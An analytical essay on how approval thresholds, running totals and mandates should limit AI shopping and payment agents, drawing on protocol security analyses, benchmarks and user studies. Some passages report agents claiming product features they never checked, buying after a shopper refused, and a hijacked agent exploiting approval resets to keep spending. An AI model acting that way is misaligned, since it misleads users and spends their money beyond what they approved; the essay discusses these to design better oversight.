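Resetting the count after each approval is harder to justify for an agent than for a bank. A correct PIN suggests that the customer made the earlier payments too, but a user who approves an agent's fifth purchase shows only that she wants that one. The first four could all be mistakes. When a running total triggers a request for approval, the screen should therefore list everything the agent has bought since the previous request. A list takes longer to read, but it lets the user catch errors while there may still be time to return the goods.

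### The right price for the wrong item

The size 41 shoes cost $95, which is under the $100 limit, and the shop is genuine. The size 39 pair costs the same, so no condition about money would distinguish the two. The mandate must include an item description, preferably a product code that identifies the exact size.

This can work well for repeat purchases. In the hypothetical week of shopping at the start, no amount threshold could stop both the wrong phone case and the wrong shoes without interrupting a purchase the user wanted. Suppose she has bought the other items (batteries, dog food and ink) before. An agent that asks only about products she hasn't bought before would ask about just the phone case and the shoes, which would stop both mistakes without interrupting any purchase she wanted.

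The example is favourable because both mistakes involve new products. An agent could also reorder dog food for a dog that has died, or ink for a printer the user has replaced. If the user were buying things for a new flat, almost everything would be new, so the agent would ask about nearly every purchase. The user would also have to answer questions in advance about sizes, colours and acceptable substitutes. A request such as "a decent pair of running shoes" has no product code until the agent chooses a pair, so the agent has to show the user its choice.

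A list of items is also hard to enforce across several shops. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's item list doesn't by itself divide one mandate among several checkouts. If a user wants a tent and a stove from whichever shops are cheapest, other software has to record that the agent has already bought the tent.

### When several companies keep their own totals

A running total limits overall spending only if it includes every payment. The default cap in Stripe Projects, for example, applies to each provider separately, so the total an agent can spend grows with the number of providers. The same thing can happen within a single mandate. Dakota, which provides stablecoin payments to businesses, warns in its early-access documentation, *Amend a mandate*, that a cap of 10,000 per payee permits 30,000 if the mandate lists three payees.

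Dakota's solution is an aggregate ceiling, one limit on everything the mandate pays out. A business can't add a payee to an existing mandate unless the mandate has such a ceiling on either the amount or the number of payments. Otherwise, adding a payee would raise the total the agent could spend without anyone approving the increase.

An aggregate ceiling is easy to enforce when one company handles every payment. Two wallets that keep separate totals can't enforce it between them.

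The user could instead divide the budget in advance. *Concordat* (2026) does this when one agent hands work to another: it subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so they can't both spend the same money. (An early version accepted negative amounts, which could increase the first agent's allowance. The next version fixed this.) A user with two wallets might allot $600 of a $1,000 budget to one and $400 to the other. But a $450 desk would then need a new approval if the first wallet had only $300 left, even though the total left in the budget could cover it.

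It also matters when the software counts a payment. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget obtains three single-use cards, each with a $400 limit, before it buys anything. It has spent nothing, but the cards allow $1,200 of spending. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example of a payment ledger that prevents this by recording each limit when the agent requests it, including fees and retries. Such a ledger would block the third card. It might also block a purchase the user could afford, if the agent spent less than the limits on the first two cards.

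### Budgets that restart

Replacing a mandate can reset the spending total. Dakota originally required a business that wanted to change a limit to cancel the mandate and create a new one. Its system recorded spending separately for each mandate, so the new one started from zero.

Suppose an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit, and the business raises the limit to 20,000.

| How the business changes the limit | Left to spend this month | Possible total for the month |
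| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels the mandate and creates a new one | 20,000 | 29,000 |
| Amends the existing mandate | 11,000 | 20,000 |

Under the amendment procedure, each change creates a new version of the same mandate, and past spending carries over. A recognised signer other than the one the mandate is bound to must approve the change. The signature covers the version number, so nobody can reuse it to approve a later version.

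A user who lowers a monthly limit may be surprised that earlier spending still counts against it. If she cuts the limit from 10,000 to 5,000 after the agent has spent 9,000, the agent can't pay anyone until the next month. Dakota's documentation recommends explaining this to users, who may think they are only asking the agent to spend less.

Amendments don't remove the problem entirely. To change the period of a limit, for instance from monthly to weekly, the business must still cancel the mandate and create a new one, which would apparently restart the budget as before.

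Mandates that expire have a similar weakness. Suppose a user signs a one-month mandate for €300, and her agent spends €250 in two weeks. If she then signs a new €300 mandate, the agent could spend €550 within the month, or €600 if the old mandate remains valid. To prevent this, a wallet could keep one running total for the user and her agent instead of a separate total for each mandate. It should at least show "€250 already spent this month" on the renewal screen.

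### What the 2026 security analyses found

Researchers have begun to test whether agent payment protocols enforce the limits that users approve. Jiang, Yu and colleagues built formal models of AP2, x402, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo (*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, 2026). They used a program called Tamarin to search the models for permitted sequences of steps that break a stated rule. They reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and reported 40 new inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2.

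In the typical weakness, each step was valid by itself, but the steps were inconsistent about the terms of the purchase or whether a payment had already happened. Some known problems affect counting. AP2's checks on budgets and repeat payments lacked a shared record that updates in a single step, and its software kit didn't enforce how often a payment may recur. In the Machine Payments Protocol model, one service can count twice against an agent's budget if the agent never receives a reply and repeats its request.

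The repairs link authorisation, payment and delivery to the same transaction, and record a request together with its cost and result. Jiang and colleagues added the missing rule to each model and confirmed that the failure no longer occurred. Their results apply to the models and don't prove that products on the market have the same flaws.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that misleading information can shape a mandate before the user signs it. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they tested these eight on a system they built.

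They recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and state clearly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. The software should also reject a maximum above the limit the user gave. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes a trustworthy screen as only a partial solution. A user can read "$100 maximum" correctly and still not notice that the mandate leaves out her shoe size.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted a broader survey, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), for which they screened 1,237 unique database records and added protocol documents and incident reports. They identified 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another, though they consider some of these speculative. They recommend safeguards at several levels, because a check on the payment alone can't correct a bad decision by the agent.

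### What a wallet must limit

Even a correct mandate may not protect the user if her wallet signs a broader permission. You et al. give the example of a user who lets an agent pay a coffee merchant up to $25 by Friday. Her wallet may sign a permission that displays the right merchant, amount and date. But for one common type of permission, the date only limits when someone can activate it. The money could leave after Friday and go to someone other than the merchant.

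They proved that, if a mandate has a fixed list of payees, a maximum total and an expiry date, a wallet authorisation can match it only if the authorisation limits all three of these:

- who can receive the money
- the total amount, including repeat payments
- when the payments can take place

If the recipient is left open, someone can direct the money to a payee outside the list. If the total is left open, the payments can exceed the maximum. If the time is left open, a payment can fall outside the permitted dates. A full match also requires the right currency and blockchain network.

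The proof covers 13 types of cryptocurrency authorisation and doesn't apply to card payments. It assumes that:

- the contracts on the blockchain behave as their code specifies
- the user has no other active permissions, apart from approvals of certain trusted contracts
- her balance is larger than the mandate's maximum
- an ordinary transfer takes place as soon as she signs it
- anyone who holds the authorisation might misuse it, including the merchant

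The researchers also generated 2,130 test authorisations, of which 1,680 allowed a payment outside the mandate. Of those 1,680, 265 passed both a check of the displayed details and a check against a list of approved addresses. The researchers' own checker rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The researchers chose the types of fault, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in real wallets.

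All three limits concern the money. An authorisation could meet all of them, paying the right shop $95 on the right day, and still buy size 41 shoes when the user wanted a different size.

### The same $50 for different users

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much money the user has. Suppose one person has $200 left each month after paying her bills and another has $5,000. A $50 mistake costs the first a quarter of her spare money and the second 1%. With a $50 threshold, the agent would make the purchase for either of them without asking.

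Banks can use the same €30 limit for rich and poor customers partly because customers seldom bear the loss when a bank skips SCA and a thief makes the payment. When an agent buys the wrong item within its limit, the user usually bears the loss unless she can return the item. Her finances therefore matter more in setting an agent's threshold than in setting a bank's.

Users also differ in how much they mind being asked. A wealthier user may prefer a higher threshold because she can absorb more mistakes and would pay more to avoid interruptions. But wealth alone doesn't determine the preference, since some wealthy people want to check every purchase and some people with little money have no time to.

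Even for one person, the right threshold can change within a month. A $40 purchase that is harmless on payday may cause a missed bill if it is made two weeks later. An agent could ask about smaller purchases when the account balance is low, but the wallet would have to know the balance, and people with the least money would be asked most often. The wallet should also hide the threshold from shops, which could use it to guess how much a customer can afford.

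## How could the amount that triggers a question be calculated?

If no single amount suits every user, a wallet needs a way to work one out. A question is worth asking when the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than the trouble it causes. Four quantities are enough to compare the two:

- **p**, the chance that a purchase is wrong
- **r**, the share of the price that the user can't recover if it is wrong
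- **q**, the chance that she catches the error when the agent asks
- **c**, the cost to her of one interruption, in money

### The break-even amount

If the agent spends an amount A without asking, the expected loss is p × r × A. If it asks, the user catches a share q of the errors, so asking saves p × r × q × A and costs c. It pays when:

**A > c ÷ (p × r × q)**

Suppose an interruption costs the user 50 cents and 2% of the agent's purchases are wrong. Suppose also that she loses half the price of a wrong purchase and catches 60% of errors when asked. The break-even amount is $0.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6), or about $83. The other rows each change one of these values.

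| Case | c | p | r | q | Ask above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | $0.50 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | $83 |
| More accurate agent | $0.50 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | $333 |
| Less attentive user | $0.50 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | $250 |
| Nothing refundable | $0.50 | 2% | 1 | 0.6 | $42 |
| Cheaper interruption | $0.05 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | $8 |

With the starting values, the agent should ask whenever the user could permanently lose more than $42, whatever the price. It would therefore ask about a $60 non-refundable ticket but not about a $400 hotel booking that she can cancel for free.

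*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should check a figure when checking lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the check divided by the loss from an error.

A user study gives some idea of c and q. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action, which took them 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per question.

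At $20 an hour, eight seconds is worth about 4 cents. Most of the 50 cents must therefore come from other costs, such as a phone buzzing during dinner or a price that rises before she answers. Yan's participants were already sitting at the screen, so the study doesn't measure those costs. If an interruption cost 5 cents instead of 50, the threshold would fall from $83 to $8.

The same group refused 65% of requests to add $12 travel insurance and 68% of requests to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, close to the assumed q of 0.6. But an unrequested lounge pass is easier to notice than a wrong shoe size, and no one in the group was spending their own money.

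These participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, which the formula does not include. If each mistaken refusal cost $1, these refusals would add about 6 cents to the average cost of a question and raise the threshold from $83 to about $93.

### Why a less attentive user gets fewer questions

An agent should ask less often when its user misses more errors. If she catches only one error in five, a question about an $83 purchase prevents about 17 cents of expected loss but costs 50 cents, so asking is worthwhile only for larger purchases.

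The agent still makes errors, however. The largest purchase it can make without asking carries an expected loss of $2.50 under the $250 threshold, compared with 83 cents under the $83 threshold. Protection has to come from measures that work whether or not she reads the screen: a spending cap, which limits the amount at risk, or refunds, which lower r.

The formula could also reward bad design. A company with a cluttered approval screen would have a low q, so its agent could spend more without asking. Anyone who uses the formula as a standard should set a minimum for q and require companies below it to improve their screens first.

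We also can't treat q as fixed when we change the threshold, because a lower threshold means more questions, and people may stop reading them. Suppose a household's agent makes 40 purchases a month and attention falls as shown here, using invented values of q.

| Threshold in use | Questions a month | q | Break-even amount at that q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 40 | 0.3 | $167 |
| $50 | 16 | 0.5 | $100 |
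| $83 | 4 | 0.6 | $83 |

$83 is the only threshold for which the calculation gives back the same amount. If a designer measured q at 0.6 with four questions a month and then lowered the threshold to $50, each question would provide less protection than she expected.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes fatigue in a simulation of people who review a coding agent's actions. In the simulation, asking more questions improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse. The fatigue curve still needs to be fitted to real reviewers.

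Yan's results suggest that asking people fewer questions does not always lead to better answers. Participants who saw 18 questions blocked 60% of the unrequested actions. Another group saw only ten, because a model had approved the rest, and blocked 54%. A third group set its own rules in advance and saw about 11 questions, but refused only a third of the unrequested actions that reached it. These participants may have trusted the system more because they had set it up, though the designs differed in too many ways to tell. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens over months.

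### How often do agents buy the wrong thing?

The 2% error rate is an assumption. No company appears to have published the share of its agent's real purchases that users considered wrong, so the available figures come from tests.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 payment tasks each. The agents paid simulated sellers in real USDC. The share of tasks with at least one payment or budget error ranged from zero for five of the models to 35% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the other starting values stayed the same, a 35% error rate would put the break-even amount below $5.

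That would be a misuse of the figure, because 26 of the 80 tasks centred on dishonest or faulty sellers, and many payments were a cent or less. An error could also cost very little. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid a seller $0.001 a second time for data it already had. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the data elsewhere for $0.010, and passed, although it spent more in total.

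Paying twice or paying above the listed price was the main cause of 63% of the failures. Software can catch both errors by comparing a request with past receipts and the price list, which lowers p without asking the user anything. Chen and colleagues recommend using such checks and basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance. Their company runs the gateway they used to access the models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

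Shopping tests come closer to the case of the size 41 shoes. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set 145 difficult requests with many conditions, and GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% on finding the right products. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents failed about 5–7% of individual conditions but a much larger share of whole baskets. An agent with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent conditions will fail at least one about 40% of the time.

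The kind of error also matters, because asking the user helps only if the approval screen shows what went wrong. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analysed 69 failed runs by GPT-5 and found that in 39% the agent claimed a product feature it hadn't checked. An approval screen that repeated the claim would not reveal the error. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at the "buy now" step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had refused.

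A high completion rate can also hide errors. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the agent that most often reached the shopper's goal also tended to put too much in the basket.

Most of these shopping tests used models that companies have since replaced, and researchers deliberately pick hard requests. An agent that reorders the same dog food could be wrong far less than 2% of the time, while one choosing "a decent pair of running shoes" could be wrong far more often, so using a single p for both would be misleading.

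### What limits do users want?

Surveys show that most people are reluctant to let an agent pay alone, but they provide little information about amounts. Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries (in January 2026, according to Chain Store Age). It found that 9% were open to fully autonomous purchases, while 32% would let an agent choose the product but make the payment themselves. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with autonomous payment even if they could set spending limits in advance.

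When Yan let 35 participants choose a standing rule for spending money, 31 chose "ask". The rule covered all spending, so we don't know how many would have chosen "ask above $50".

The most detailed study, *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), comes from the research arm of the fashion retailer ZOZO. It asked 15 people to imagine delegating purchases and to choose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Even in the most favourable case, where the item fitted the shopper's taste, the price was normal and returns were possible, 37 of 63 answers were "don't buy" or "confirm first".

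For people like this, c may be zero or negative, because they would rather see the purchase than be left alone. Under the break-even formula, the agent should then ask every time, as Link and ChatGPT Wallet do.

Participants often disagreed with one another, but each was fairly consistent. With 30–40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model correctly predicted in about 79% of new cases whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. For the one participant tested, the predictions didn't carry over well between clothes and hotels. A wallet could therefore estimate a user's threshold from her approvals, separately for each kind of purchase.

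The amount could also start low. The Diplomat (2026) reports that 31% of Accenture's respondents would be more open to autonomous buying after a few good experiences with simple, repeated purchases.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the AI agent OpenClaw, recommends a spending ceiling that the agent can't exceed, rather than an alert after the money is spent. But a ceiling doesn't replace a threshold for asking the user. When Shimizu and colleagues gave 16 models a stated maximum price and fairly permissive instructions, the models bought 91–99% of otherwise suitable items at prices from 12% to 90% of the maximum, and almost never bought above it. A user who sets a $100 maximum shouldn't expect the agent to become more careful at $90.

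### What the EU's card limits would imply

We could also calculate the amount from the loss that bank regulators accept on an unchecked payment. The reference fraud rates in the TRA exemption imply an expected loss of 5 to 15 cents on a card payment at the limit. Dividing that loss by an agent's error rate gives the amount that triggers a question.

| EU card limit | Expected loss at the limit | Limit for an agent with a 1% error rate |
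| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | €0.13 | €13 |
| €250 | €0.15 | €15 |
| €500 | €0.05 | €5 |

At the highest of these losses, €0.15, an agent that makes a wrong purchase 1% of the time could spend up to €15 on a purchase without asking. If users recovered half the price of wrong purchases, the limit would be €30.

The comparison is rough because the EU's rates measure the share of money lost to fraud, while the agent's 1% error rate is a share of purchases. The EU's rates also include payments that went through SCA, so they describe the fraud that remains after banks' checks, whereas the agent's error rate applies before anyone checks. Banks or merchants usually pay for fraud on unchecked payments, while the user usually pays for the wrong shoes. The regulators never presented their table as a fixed tolerance for loss, and the drop to 5 cents at the top level suggests it doesn't reflect one.

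The break-even formula gives a much higher limit. With a 1% error rate, no refunds and the same c and q as before, the agent should ask before spending more than about 83 euros or dollars. The limit would fall to €15 if an interruption cost only 9 cents, or about 16 seconds at €20 an hour, which is plausible for a user who has her phone in her hand.

### A limit that follows the agent's record

The amounts may transfer badly, but the TRA exemption has another useful feature: a provider's limit depends on its measured performance. An agent's limit could do the same, based on this rate:

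**Loss rate = unrecoverable value of wrong purchases ÷ value of all purchases**

Both values should include purchases that the user refused. Otherwise, an agent that asked constantly would look accurate because its user caught its mistakes.

| Audited loss rate | Agent asks above |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | $42 |
| 1% | $83 |
| 0.5% | $167 |
| 0.25% | $333 |

These amounts again assume that an interruption costs 50 cents and the user catches 60% of errors.

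Under the European Commission's rules, a provider loses a TRA limit after two bad quarters and can regain it after one good one. For agents, it seems safer to lower the limit after one bad quarter and raise it only after two good ones, because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. In Agent Money Benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 made payment or budget errors in 5% of tasks, while Fable 5.2 made none. Each new version of an agent should therefore have its own record and a low limit until it has been tested.

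It takes many purchases to establish that an agent's error rate is low. If an agent makes no errors in n purchases, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The five models with no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks could still have a rate of nearly 4%, which would justify a threshold of about $45 at the starting values. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 purchases without an error. A household that makes 40 purchases a month would need 15 months to reach that number, so the operator would have to combine data from many users.

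| Quantity | How to measure it | Who would do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Ask a random sample of users, after delivery, whether the purchase was what they wanted | Operator, with an outside auditor choosing the sample |
| r | Compare refunds with prices, postage and fees | Wallet and merchants |
| q | Show consenting users some requests that contain deliberate errors | Operator, with the auditor checking the results |
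| c | Record answering times and missed purchases, and ask users what they would accept to be interrupted | Wallet |

Return rates alone wouldn't be enough to calculate p, because some people keep the wrong item and others send back the right one. For q, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting known errors and treats those that users miss as direct evidence of weakened judgement.

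The auditor should report separate error rates for different kinds of purchase. Otherwise, an operator could lower its average error rate by adding thousands of easy dog-food orders, and so earn a higher limit for flights. Operators have little reason to measure these rates voluntarily, since they rarely pay for mistakes, so a card network or wallet could require an audit before it lets an agent spend without asking.

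### One month under four policies

The formula treats each purchase separately, but one mistake can lead to another. An agent that buys the wrong printer may then buy the wrong ink. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how many of an agent's actions a person should review. When the expected harm from one action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, a rule based on each action alone would never require a review, but under this model a person should still review about a fifth of the actions.

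A running total deals with series more simply. To see what it adds, suppose the household's 40 purchases look like this.

| Purchases in the month | Price each | p | r | Expected loss each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 repeat household orders | $20 | 0.5% | 0.5 | $0.05 |
| 8 new items of clothing | $60 | 5% | 0.2 | $0.60 |
| 4 non-refundable tickets | $70 | 4% | 1 | $2.80 |
| 4 larger items from new shops | $200 | 4% | 0.3 | $2.40 |

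Each week the agent buys one larger item, then places six household orders and buys a ticket and two items of clothing. If it never asked, the expected loss would be $26.80. Under the running-total policy, the agent can spend up to $250 without asking. The total includes the current purchase and resets after each approval. Under the risk-based policy, the agent asks when the expected loss on a purchase is above 83 cents, the break-even level when c is 50 cents and q is 0.6. We assume that q is 0.3 when the agent always asks and 0.6 under the other policies.

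| Policy | Questions | Cost of interruptions | Remaining expected loss | Total cost | Most the agent can spend between approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always ask | 40 | $20.00 | $18.76 | $38.76 | $0 |
| Fixed $83 threshold | 4 | $2.00 | $21.04 | $23.04 | No limit |
| $83 threshold and $250 running total | 8 | $4.00 | $19.60 | $23.60 | $250 |
| Risk-based step-up | 8 | $4.00 | $14.32 | $18.32 | No limit |

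Always asking costs more than never asking, and would even if the user's attention didn't fall. The fixed threshold doesn't trigger a question about the tickets, which have the largest expected loss of any purchase in the month.

The running total costs 56 cents more than the fixed threshold alone, because its extra questions are about clothes that the household could mostly return. But it stops a hijacked or confused agent from making $80 purchases all night. The expected losses in the table don't include that rare disaster, and 56 cents seems a good price for insurance against it.

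The risk-based policy does best because the agent asks about both the tickets and the larger items. Adding the $250 running total wouldn't create any extra questions in this month, so the household could have both the lowest cost and the limit. But this result assumes the agent knows p and r perfectly. If it mistook the tickets for refundable ones, it would ask only about the larger items, as it does under the fixed threshold.

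Shimizu and colleagues provide some evidence that risk-based questions can work. They had a second, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, and ask her if it didn't. This stopped every automatic purchase in the weak-evidence cases with 181 questions, compared with 657 for an agent that always asked. Relying on the shopping model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of those purchases, so the agent that chose the product shouldn't also score the risk. However, the researchers designed the weak evidence themselves and didn't test the check on real shopping sites.

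### When one approval leaves the limits unchanged

If the running total resets after each approval, a hijacked agent could propose something the user obviously wants, get her approval and then spend another $250 without asking.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that avoids this. The writers work for ChainIT, which sells the system. In their example, Jane, the finance director of a fictional company, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from an established supplier without asking.

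The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Jane and a second authorised person must both approve that exact payment, and if anyone changes the amount or the destination account, the approvals no longer apply. Once both approve, the payment can go ahead, but the agent's own limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000 for its next proposal.

A household wallet could keep its threshold and running total in the same way. If the user approved a $400 desk, the agent would still have to ask about a $90 chair the next day, and any purchases it had already made without asking would still count towards the $250.
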